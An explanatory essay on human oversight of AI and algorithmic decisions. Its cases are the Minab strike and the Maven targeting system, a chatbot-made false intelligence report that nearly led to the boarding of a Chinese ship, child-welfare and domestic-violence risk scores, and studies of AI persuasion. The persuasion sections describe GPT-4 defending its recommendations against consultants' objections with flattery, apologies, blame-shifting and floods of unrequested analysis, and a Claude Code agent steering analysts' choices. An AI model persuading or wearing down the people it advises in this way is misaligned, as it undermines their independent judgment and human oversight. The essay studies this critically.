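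If five reviewers each miss a given fault 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000.

Now let 15 of those 20 percentage points come from one record that all of them trust. When the record hides the fault, everybody misses it. In the other 85% of cases each reviewer misses it about 5.9% of the time, which keeps the individual rate at 20%, since 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059 ≈ 0.20. The chance that all five miss the fault is then

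0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059⁵ ≈ 0.15

or about 15%. Each reviewer is exactly as good as before, but the group is nearly 500 times more likely to fail.

| Number of reviewers | All miss the fault, errors independent | All miss the fault, one shared record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.02% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 15% |

In the shared case, a second reviewer helps a little and further reviewers add almost nothing. Adding one person who ignores the record and looks at fresh evidence helps far more. If this person also misses 20% of faults, the combined failure rate drops from 15% to 3%. If they miss half, it still drops to 7.5%. An organisation that can afford one more reviewer should therefore choose someone who uses a different source of information, even if that person is less skilled than the others.

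At Minab, the shared part of the error was probably larger than 15 points out of 20, because every reviewer started from the site's classification as an IRGC facility.

That belief may also have affected how they interpreted the imagery, since someone sure that the site was a naval base would not find a fence across it suspicious. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, some three years after the fence and the separate entrance appeared, and may have shown both. Albergotti's sources thought that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones.

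### What is established and what remains disputed

Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, figures that CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) repeats. Military Times, citing United Nations and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead in all, more than 100 of them under the age of 12. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The conflict research group Airwars describes in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* how it spent months using open sources to record the victims by name and age, and documented more than 100 schoolchildren among them.

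Some of this disagreement may be a labelling error, because some reports give 168 as the number of children and others give it as the total. The Amnesty and UN totals are almost the same, so a figure near 157 is plausible, but no source has explained why the Iranian count differs.

There is little doubt that the United States carried out the strike. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, and an American official confirmed this to The Washington Post (2026) the same day. President Donald Trump had first blamed Iran, and as of September the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and Outlook India reports that the United States denies the mission's claims. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that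 using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require of an attacker.

AI's role in the strike is the most contested question. The former officials Albergotti cites blame the people who build and maintain target lists. They say AI might well have prevented the error, because software can take in far more satellite imagery and public information than human analysts can. They also say the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and the Minab compound was neither. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. But Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, and The Washington Post had reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets for the campaign.

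These accounts are closer than they seem. The false information came from people, and nobody has produced evidence that Maven altered it. Maven could still have recommended the site, since a system that ranks database entries will also rank incorrect ones. The important disagreement is about speed. If the military could not have approved 1,000 targets in a few days without Maven, then the software helped leave reviewers without time to check them again. Blaming the data alone ignores Maven's possible role in that lack of time. David Petraeus, a retired general, also leaves it out when he says he believes a human made the final decision, although he is very probably right about that.

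The full inquiry might settle some of this. Within a week of the strike, staff had completed the first two stages of a standard damage assessment, which pointed to American responsibility. CNN reported that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A general from outside CENTCOM conducted a separate investigation and delivered the findings to CENTCOM in April. Sources told CNN that only a handful of officers could see what the service members involved had told the investigators.

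One official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced the missing third stage, that the two could not run together, and that the later delay came from failures going back years. Another source disagreed, saying both could have run at the same time. According to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons’ Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn*, this source also thought that senior figures feared another embarrassing result. In 2025, a third-stage assessment had found that American strikes did not "obliterate" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contrary to Trump's claim. The finding became public, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, lost his job over it.

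That is one anonymous person's reading of other people's motives, so it deserves some caution. But any analyst could see what had happened to Kruse, and the effect on willingness to report bad news is the same whether or not anyone intended it. The secrecy also meant that commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not read what had gone wrong at Minab.

### Changes to Maven and to targeting

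CENTCOM has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Bloomberg reported dozens of changes to Maven in September. 72news.ru, a Russian site relaying that report, lists AI checks on what a building is used for and new open data sources for tracking where civilians are. Palantir also added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that might disqualify it.

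These changes address the right fault. Public maps, business listings and school websites come from outside the military database, so they supply the kind of evidence a sixth reviewer would need. Reuters found the Minab school in a listing of Iranian businesses. Software can check thousands of targets against such sources in the time a person needs to check a few.

One reason for doubt is that the staff who wrongly expected Maven to catch stale records in February may check even less themselves after the upgrade, when that expectation will be partly right. Fewer people will then be looking for a school that the software misses because it has no website. Another is that commanders may still approve targets after the software finds a problem, as they did in February despite correct alerts. None of the reports on the changes mentions a rule that a disqualifying finding blocks a strike until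 someone outside the chain of command has resolved it. Some defence officials have warned privately that a repeat of Minab remains likely.

The military has also come to depend more on Maven. In March, within weeks of the strike, the Pentagon made it a "program of record", which secures long-term funding. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. By September Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, according to an official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Merging systems could have kept the 2019 note from being lost in a separate tool. It also means that more people will get their information from one place, so an error there will reach all of them.

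### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

The second case became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four anonymous sources. The fullest retelling, Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, allows a reconstruction in five steps.

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
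2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again, this time to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship, which was in the Middle East. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
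5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped.

The third step, putting the chatbot's answer in the format of an official report, did as much damage as the second. Most officers would want to know the source of an answer that plainly came from a chatbot. In a report, the same answer looks like the work of a trained analyst who has weighed the sources. Decision-makers are used to trusting such documents, and nothing in the format showed them that this one was different. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a crisis-simulation programme at Stanford University, told Keating (2026), for *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, that poor analysts have always failed to pass on the uncertainty in their data. She said AI makes it much easier to feel confident and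 much harder to see where the data came from.

Several intelligence veterans described to CNN pressures that make such a report more likely. They said AI pushes analysts to produce and distribute their work faster, and younger analysts question the tools less. Different parts of the government use different tools under different instructions, with no single standard for verifying the output. One source said the false output was not an isolated case in the intelligence agencies.

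CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* suggested that the distinction between commercial and government products matters little, because the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". Most accounts say that the chatbot misidentified the cargo, but a summary in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistake to the analyst. Keating notes that the reporting does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI.

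The largest gap in the public accounts is how the false report was caught. Nobody has reported who first doubted it, what prompted the doubt or whom that person told. The doubt may have come from a junior officer who knew something about shipping, a commander who wanted to see the evidence before confronting China, or a routine last check. These possibilities would support very different conclusions about which safeguards to build, and nothing published favours one of them.

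One source said that the report "almost started a war", which is a judgment about what China would have done. Boarding a ship is partly reversible, because the boarding party can apologise and leave when it finds no nuclear components. The irreversible harm would have come from shots fired during the boarding or from escalation afterwards. Both were possible with armed Americans on a Chinese vessel in the middle of a war, but no one can reliably estimate how likely they were.

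### Why one doubt arrived in time

The doubt about Minab did not reach planners in nearly seven years, so lack of time cannot explain the failure. The analyst's note was in a tool that planners did not use, and no procedure required anyone to pass it on. Officials had at most a few weeks, and perhaps only hours, to question the ship report, but they were evidently close enough to the operation for their question to stop it.

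The two actions also attracted very different amounts of attention. Boarding a Chinese ship over nuclear cargo was a single, extraordinary operation, and any senior officer would have seen the danger of getting it wrong. The Minab site was one of more than 1,000 targets on a list, and its label suggested an ordinary military target. Officers tend to look hardest at decisions that seem important, but a wrong label can make a serious decision look routine. This is a reason to apply a fixed check to every target, because a check that depends on someone sensing danger will miss cases where the error hides it.

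No source describes a dedicated channel for dissent in the ship case. Someone checked again and was believed, luckily before the boarding party reached the ship. The same was largely true of Petrov, who happened to know the software. The outcome does not prove that ordinary human oversight works, partly because the case became public after officials caught the error and four people told CNN about it. If a false report led to an operation and nobody ever checked it, no one would know there was an error to report.

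A dedicated channel would have helped most in 2019. It could have been as simple as a flag on the site's entry, which would show the analyst's doubt to anyone who opened it and require a written answer. The bypassed alerts suggest that a flag alone is not enough when the officer who clears it is also the one in a hurry. But those alerts were generic, and "this record is old" is easier to dismiss than "an analyst thinks this is no longer a military building". An officer who approved a strike despite the second message would have had far more to explain afterwards.

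### What senators asked for

In his letter of July 2026, Kaine first asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about potential targets, and what procedures exist for reviewing a target once somebody has questioned its accuracy. He also asked who still had to approve the Minab report and by what criteria, and he set a deadline of 14 August. Around two dozen Democratic senators separately told Hegseth and Cooper that there was no justification for withholding an unclassified account of the inquiry.

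In September three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Hegseth and the director of national intelligence about both cases. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that they wanted immediate investigations by the inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of the departments concerned, and more openness about the results. They also wanted the inspectors general to have unrestricted access to the two incidents and any others the government had not disclosed, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

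The senators argued that professional standards should keep AI-generated errors out of any intelligence that agencies distribute, especially when it could lead to action against a nuclear-armed country. They objected to the administration revoking National Security Memorandum 25, which dealt with AI in national security, and to a Pentagon strategy that, in their view, treats rules as obstacles to faster adoption. When Hegseth launched that strategy in January, he promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers".

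An inspector general could establish who doubted the ship report and whether the 2019 analyst ever tried to follow up on the note. We would learn more about which safeguards work from those answers than from another description of the software. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its Minab inquiry.

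## Risk scores in child protection and domestic violence

Child protection agencies and police forces use risk scores to decide which families to investigate and which women to protect, so the irreversible harm often comes from failing to act. A child stays with a violent parent, or a woman goes home without protection and her former partner kills her. An override may therefore have to start an action, whereas at Minab somebody needed to stop one. Acting wrongly can also do lasting harm, since an investigation may end with a child in foster care.

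Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, often went against the risk scores they were given, while Spanish police officers rarely change theirs.

### The Allegheny score and the call worker's choice

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone phones the child-abuse hotline, a call worker either "screens in" the report, which sends a social worker to visit the family, or screens it out. Some reports, such as those of bodily injury or sexual abuse, require an investigation whatever the worker thinks.

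For the others, the tool calculates a risk score from hundreds of items in county records, including earlier child-welfare cases, criminal history and use of public benefits. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version. One model estimated the chance that the authorities would later remove the child from home, and another estimated the chance of a further call about the same child. The software converted both estimates to a scale from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the report. If the removal score reached 18, the worker also saw the label "mandatory screen-in". Even then, the worker could screen the report out with a supervisor's approval.

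### When the displayed scores were wrong

Some time after the launch, a technical fault was discovered. Database queries were returning zeros for some facts about a family, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The fault gave De-Arteaga and colleagues an experiment that nobody could ethically have set up with real children. They recalculated the score that each worker should have seen and compared it with the worker's decision. They analysed 11,802 reports in which the worker had a choice. The data ran from January 2015, before the launch, to December 2017.

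Workers responded to the tool by screening in more of the reports with high scores, though they still screened in about 45% of reports overall. Of the reports that the model would have labelled mandatory if it had correct data, they screened in 58% before the launch and 71% after it.

They also noticed many of the errors.

| What the worker saw | Was it correct? | Share screened in |
|---|---|---|
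| Score of 11 to 15 | Too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Correct or too high | About 30% |
| "Mandatory screen-in" | All such reports, right and wrong | 66% |
| "Mandatory screen-in" | Label displayed in error | 57% |

The workers did best with families whose score was too low. Social workers who later visited these families opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the other families with displayed scores of 11 to 15. So the workers' extra suspicion was often justified, at least in the judgment of the colleagues who made the visits.

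Screeners were worse at rejecting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, and they clearly rejected the high ones only at the top of the scale. Even there, they screened in 57% of the reports that had received the mandatory label by mistake. This pattern is preferable if the priority is to avoid leaving a child in danger, but it subjects some families to unnecessary investigations.

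The workers could spot errors because they had heard the call and could open the county's records themselves. The fault corrupted the score but not the records, so workers could still read the family history that the tool had counted as zero. The workers had also learned the job before the score existed. The tool showed no reasons for its score. The study suggests that a list of the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

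In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the model would have produced with correct data. Nobody knows the children's true risk. The workers had the correct data when they caught the data errors, which is probably easier than noticing that a model weighs correct data badly.

### The Allegheny tool today

These results apply to the first version of the tool, which the county replaced in December 2018. Allegheny County's undated official page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the tool as still in use and describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The county's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) gives a narrower technical description, in which the tool predicts placement in foster care.

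The two differ because placement depends partly on the agency's own decisions. If the agency has been too quick to remove children from one kind of family, the model will learn to give such families high scores. HRDAG (2023), a human rights data group, reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the Justice Department feared the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. A worker who checks the records for missing facts may never notice this kind of problem. Families can't easily point it out either, because they aren't allowed to know their scores, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Pulitzer Center.

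NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group critical of child removals, reported in April that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a suit by a disabled couple who allege that the county took their child because of their disabilities. The suit names only people as defendants, but the group expects the algorithm to come under scrutiny in the case too.

### How Spanish police use VioGén

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in July 2007 to assess the risk that a woman who has suffered violence from a current or former partner will suffer it again. By January 2025, police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which sets out the current procedure.

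A police officer interviews the woman, compares her account with any other sources, and completes a form. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), a review by a team at the University of Valencia, describes the version before the latest one. It had 35 indicators, covering matters such as past violence, the man's behaviour and threats to children. A secret formula, which did not learn from new cases, turned the answers into one of five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Each level required police measures, from advice and emergency phone numbers to permanent protection.

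Officers can raise the level if they know something that the form leaves out, but they can't lower it.

Police are said to leave VioGén's risk level unchanged 95% of the time. The figure is best known from Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, had offered Spain's interior ministry a free internal audit, but it never happened, so Eticas worked without the code or the case data. It took the 95% from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona rather than counting overrides itself. A decade later, officials gave the New York Times about the same figure, according to the newspaper's investigation, reprinted in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

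The 95% agreement rate is weak evidence for Eticas's conclusion that officers are handing their decision to the system, though the conclusion may be true. An officer who thinks a level is too high has no way to record this and is counted as agreeing. Officers also use much of their own judgment in filling out the form. Two of them told the Valencia team that nearly every indicator requires judgment, such as whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated. A worried officer can therefore get a higher level by answering "yes" more often, without overriding the system.

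### Women killed after a low rating

At least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment, according to government figures in The Star's article. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

The table compares the deaths with the number of women at each level, using older figures from Martínez Garay's review. The last column is approximate because the periods differ.

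| Risk level | Average active cases, 2013–2015 | Women killed after this rating, 2007–2016 | Deaths per year as a share of active cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 43,809 | 40 | 0.01% |
| Low | 13,200 | 24 | 0.02% |
| Medium | 2,861 | 13 | 0.05% |
| High | 124 | 4 | 0.32% |
| Extreme | 10 | 0 | – |

A woman rated high was roughly thirty times as likely to be killed as one rated negligible, so the ratings did distinguish between levels of risk. But the two lowest levels included 95% of active cases and 64 of the 81 deaths in the table. Those 64 deaths amount to about six a year among some 57,000 women. An officer who saw a low rating had little chance of identifying those six women without evidence that the form did not collect.

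Published counts of women killed after reporting abuse differ. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* cites an Eticas count of 71 such deaths between 2003 and 2021. The Valencia review gives 94 for 2007 to 2016 alone, so the Eticas count is probably incomplete.

Officers sometimes overrode the ratings of women who were later killed. In a 2019 case, an officer raised the level from negligible to low, and in a 2020 case, another raised it from low to medium. Both officers were right to raise the level, but one level was not enough.

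In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation aimed at lethal violence, which uses 13 of the 35 indicators and can raise the risk level automatically. It flagged none of the women killed after a complaint that year and one of those killed in 2020. The Valencia team considered it too early to judge the change and noted that these figures leave out any woman the alert saved.

### VioGén-2

The current version, VioGén-2, started running in October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025), and its new procedure took effect in mid-2025. The ministry abolished the "negligible" risk level, acknowledging that some women with that rating later suffered serious assaults. The lowest level is now "low", and police must reassess women at that level within 60 days if court measures are in force and within 90 days otherwise.

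Officers still can't lower a risk level, but the new procedure tries to improve the information behind the score. Officers must seek out several sources and leave as few indicators as possible marked "not known". They complete a first assessment before the woman leaves the police station and have up to 72 hours to settle the final one. Staff must pass compulsory training and renew it periodically.

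VioGén-2 remains in use. Its official site, the Spanish Interior Ministry's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*, reports that a board meets regularly to evaluate fatal cases. Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of the new version. The 95% figure and the deaths in the table both come from earlier versions.

### Why overrides were common in Allegheny and rare in Spain

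The raw rates are not directly comparable. Allegheny's workers, who screened out about a third of the reports labelled mandatory, were deciding how to act on a report, with the score as one consideration. A Spanish officer changes the score itself, in one direction only, and that score determines the protection. The difference between the rates is still large enough to need explaining.

Access to outside information has the best support. The Allegheny workers had a call and a set of records that the fault had not affected. A Spanish officer often has little beyond the interview that produced the score, and the woman interviewed may be frightened, ashamed or in shock. Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been through the process, and 80% described problems answering the questions.

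Forensic doctors in Spain sometimes repeat a police risk assessment using the same form but more information. They interview the accused man, can recognise mental disorders, and see the woman when she is calmer. In 117 such cases between March 2021 and March 2022, the doctors reached the same risk level as the police in 45%, a higher level in 34% and a lower level in 21%. Judges tend to request these assessments in doubtful or severe cases, so the percentages would not hold for all women. But the doctors used the same formula and got a different level more than half the time, which suggests that better information can change a rating even if nobody becomes more willing to overrule the system.

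Time probably matters too, though neither source measures it. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that workers had time to inspect the records, and Eticas cites research suggesting that Spanish officers question the score less when their workload rises.

AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few Spanish police have training in gender-based violence and that some rely blindly on VioGén's result. The officers the Valencia team interviewed praised the ministry's courses but said there were too few places. In Allegheny, the workers' experience of deciding without a score may have helped them, and the study left open whether later recruits would do as well. Ten years after the tool's launch, those recruits probably make up much of the staff.

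Accountability is harder to assess. Allegheny's workers often rejected mandatory labels even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so an approval step does not by itself prevent overrides. Spanish officers can raise a risk level on their own judgment, but leaving it unchanged may be easier. A higher level commits the police to more work, and Eticas found it unclear who is responsible for a level that nobody changed.

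### What an override rate can and cannot show

An override rate depends on the share of scores that are wrong (*e*), the share of wrong scores that staff change (*c*), and the share of correct scores that staff change (*f*).

Override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Very different offices can therefore have the same rate, as these invented figures show.

| Office | Wrong scores (*e*) | Wrong scores changed (*c*) | Correct scores changed (*f*) | Override rate |
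|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, vigilant staff | 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Poor system, deferential staff | 25% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| Poor system, vigilant staff | 40% | 85% | 0% | 34% |
| Good system, distrustful staff | 5% | 34% | 34% | 34% |

The second office has the same override rate as the first, but 200 of every 1,000 people there are left with a wrong score. Staff in the fourth office change scores regardless of whether they are correct, yet to an outsider they look as vigilant as staff in the third.

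The Allegheny fault made it possible to estimate *c* and *f* separately. Workers rejected 43% of the mandatory labels displayed in error and 34% of all mandatory labels, so they must have rejected less than 34% of the correct ones. They could tell incorrect labels from correct ones, but only moderately well. The Spanish 95% figure does not allow separate estimates.

The ministry could have assessors independently check a random sample of cases, including those where officers left the system's level unchanged. The assessors would gather their own evidence without seeing that level. Random selection would avoid the bias in the 117 forensic cases. Officers could also record their own rating before the system displays its level, even when their rating is lower. This would show how much seeing the level changes their ratings and reveal disagreement that the present rule hides. Trainers could insert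 errors into closed files and count how many officers find them, much as Kahn and colleagues did with cadets and aircraft.

Later outcomes are a less reliable test, because protection changes them. If police guard a woman rated high-risk and nothing happens, the rating may have been wrong or the guard may have worked. One study in the Valencia review reports repeat violence in 38.7% of 194 cases that had lost police protection, compared with 13.6% of protected cases. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of protection, because the researchers drew the first group from cases that police had reopened after a new complaint.

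New complaints are also a poor measure of new violence. In a sample of Spanish cases from 2019, women born abroad had half the recorded rate of repeat violence of women born in Spain. Yet between 2015 and 2021, foreign-born women were killed after making a complaint at about five times the per capita rate of Spanish-born women. Martínez Garay's team suspects that many foreign-born women do not go back to the police after a second assault, some because they fear deportation. An evaluation should therefore count deaths and injuries from sources other than police reports. Allegheny has a similar gap in its data, because nobody visits a family after a call worker screens out the report. To find out how often those decisions are wrong, the county would have to follow up a random sample of them.

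## Consultants who challenged GPT-4

When call workers in Allegheny County doubted a risk score, they could check it against the county's records, and the software did not generate arguments for the score. A chatbot, however, replies to objections, often at length. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied how GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, replied to management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to produce more arguments for it.

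The consultants were advising a fictional company, so their mistakes could do no lasting harm. But intelligence analysts and hospital staff also use chatbots now, and when they doubt a chatbot's answer, they too may raise those doubts with the chatbot itself.

### The brand task

Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, reports that 72 consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. According to State of AI, a consultant's website, they had financial data and interview notes, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a problem beyond GPT-4's abilities. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes what appears to be the same task in another BCG experiment, where participants had to reconcile a spreadsheet with subtle clues in the interviews.

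The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified both the consultants' challenges and GPT-4's replies. A consultant could challenge GPT-4 by checking a fact, pointing out an inconsistency or arguing for a different answer. The researchers sorted the persuasive tactics in the replies into 14 types, under Aristotle's headings of credibility, logic and emotion. An apology counted as an appeal to credibility, an unrequested table as an appeal to logic, and praise for the consultant as an appeal to emotion.

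Sources differ on the study's size. A Harvard Business Review abstract gives 244 consultants instead of 72, and *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?*, a page by the training company Skills4Good AI, reports 132 attempts to validate an answer. Perhaps 244 consultants used GPT-4 and 72 of them challenged it. The average would then be 18 prompts per consultant rather than 60, which seems more plausible for a single task. The challengers would also have averaged about two attempts each, so only a few conversations may have been long enough to show how GPT-4's replies changed under repeated pressure.

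### Three stages of persuasion

Walsh describes three stages. After the first challenge, GPT-4 repeated its recommendation more forcefully and added supporting statistics. If the consultant persisted, its replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and transparency, but its conclusion stayed the same. When the consultant asked further questions, GPT-4 used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and friendly language, until the conversation resembled a sales pitch.

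One GPT-4 reply shifted blame for a problem to the consultant: "I apologize for the confusion — it seems you did not provide any financial data". Another, which State of AI quotes, praised the consultant's "sharp eye for detail".

In an invented exchange that combines these tactics, a consultant objects that GPT-4 has used last year's sales for one brand. GPT-4 replies with thanks and a corrected figure, but recommends the same brand as before. It also adds a table comparing every brand on five measures, which gives the consultant much more to check.

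### How a reply can end an objection

The consultants who challenged GPT-4 had at least doubted it, which many users never do. HeadTopics' *AIでドーピングしたコンサルの実力は* describes a separate randomised trial with 573 BCG consultants, in which those who used GPT-4 did better on unfamiliar data-science tasks. Afterwards, they were also more likely than the comparison group to expect it to solve problems that it could not. Good results can therefore leave people with less reason to question the next answer.

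A consultant who has a doubt may raise it only with the chatbot. If the reply seems to settle the matter, the consultant may never mention the doubt to a colleague, and the final recommendation will not show that anyone objected. Although nobody meant to silence the consultant, the chatbot's helpful and polite reply can suppress the doubt, as fear of supervisors did among the Polish job-centre clerks.

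The chatbot can also produce claims faster than users can check them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that large amounts of unrequested analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to abandon their expert judgment. A reply generated in a few seconds might contain ten new claims, which would take half an hour to check at three minutes each.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that speed and volume also matter with newer models. Across 18,978 conversations, AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster, because coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. However, these experiments tested deliberate persuasion and did not involve professionals defending their own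 analysis.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that this persuasive power has not appeared outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies could use it. That is a good reason not to assume that laboratory effects carry over to elections. The argument applies less to advice at work, because an employee who asks a chatbot a question has already decided to read the answer.

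### Did GPT-4 change correct judgments?

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, distinguish between suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it, and relying on it, which researchers often confuse. Randazzo and colleagues recorded the checking and GPT-4's response to it. Randazzo told Walsh that people end up persuaded, or "simply beaten down enough", to accept the output. The published accounts don't include a count of the consultants who had chosen the right brand and then gave it up, or any mention of a comparison group that received neutral replies to its challenges.

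*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger BCG trial that randomly assigned consultants to work with or without GPT-4. On a business case that seems to be the same brand task, 84.5% of those without AI answered correctly, against 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with it, according to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). Access to GPT-4 therefore made wrong answers more common. The figures don't show whether people gave in after arguing with GPT-4 or accepted its first answer.

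Downes (2026), a writer on education, doubts that the brand task has a correct answer. If several brands are defensible, GPT-4 may have been right to keep its answer, and some of the objections may have been mistaken. The 84.5% figure does suggest that the intended answer could be found, but consultants from one firm might also agree because they learned the same methods.

The classification of replies is another weakness. If apologies, corrections, comparisons and praise all count as persuasion, almost any answer to a challenge will contain some. A more informative measure would be whether GPT-4 changed its recommendation when the objection was right and kept it when the objection was wrong.

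The model's behaviour is also hard to separate from the effect of the prompts. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that the logic of systems like GPT-4 "is designed for adoption and stickiness". Downes thinks the model was imitating how people respond when asked to validate their answer. A request to justify a recommendation tends to produce a justification. The consultants also wrote their own prompts and used only one model. The researchers advise users to ask for neutral, academic replies, which implies that wording has some effect. Sending the same challenges to several models under different instructions would help to separate the two.

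### Analysts working with Claude Code

An experiment by the AI company Anthropic provides better evidence that a newer system can change experts' minds. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin asked 50 experienced analysts to use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farmers' cooperative. The analysts had to make four choices of method, each between two reasonable options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of cost.

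Unknown to the analysts, a virtual coin toss before each choice decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to change position if the evidence went against it. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, the figure would have been about 50%.

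Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for an option. They changed their choice in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and 6% when it agreed. The coin toss should have made agreement and disagreement about equally common, so these analysts ended up with the agent's option roughly 77% of the time, the average of 60% and 94%. The overall rate was 86%, so analysts without a stated view must have followed the agent more often than that. Forming an opinion first may offer some protection, but people who state opinions early may also be harder to persuade in general.

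When explaining their choices, 77% of analysts reused the agent's arguments at least once, but only 15% named it as the source. About half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, yet OBOZ.UA reports that the agent influenced them about as much as it influenced the rest. Asking experts whether they used their own judgment is therefore a poor way to check whether they did. A supervisor who reads an analyst's explanation may also mistake it for a second opinion, much as officers mistook the chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship for an analyst's finding.

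The final decision was less affected. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, against 36% when it favoured the alternative. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, the effect on the overall recommendation narrowly missed statistical significance in the main analysis (p = 0.069). By then the analysts had numerical results and a target of a 3–4% improvement in productivity. The fixed target seems to have limited the agent's influence, but the agent's earlier advice could still have shaped those results.

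Anthropic deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* adds that the study covered only one task. Both options were sound, so an analyst who changed sides was not making a mistake, and the experiment measured influence rather than harm.

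Working with the agent may even have prevented errors. Three of its 50 users made serious methodological mistakes, compared with six of the 11 analysts who chose to work without it. But the second group was less experienced, so the comparison is weak.

### Models that give way

A model that abandons every answer under pressure is not a real check either. A University of Arizona team tested seven models with 100 false statements, including "cheese is green" and the claim that coffee stunts growth. Inc. Russia reported the results, which appeared in *Scientific Reports*.

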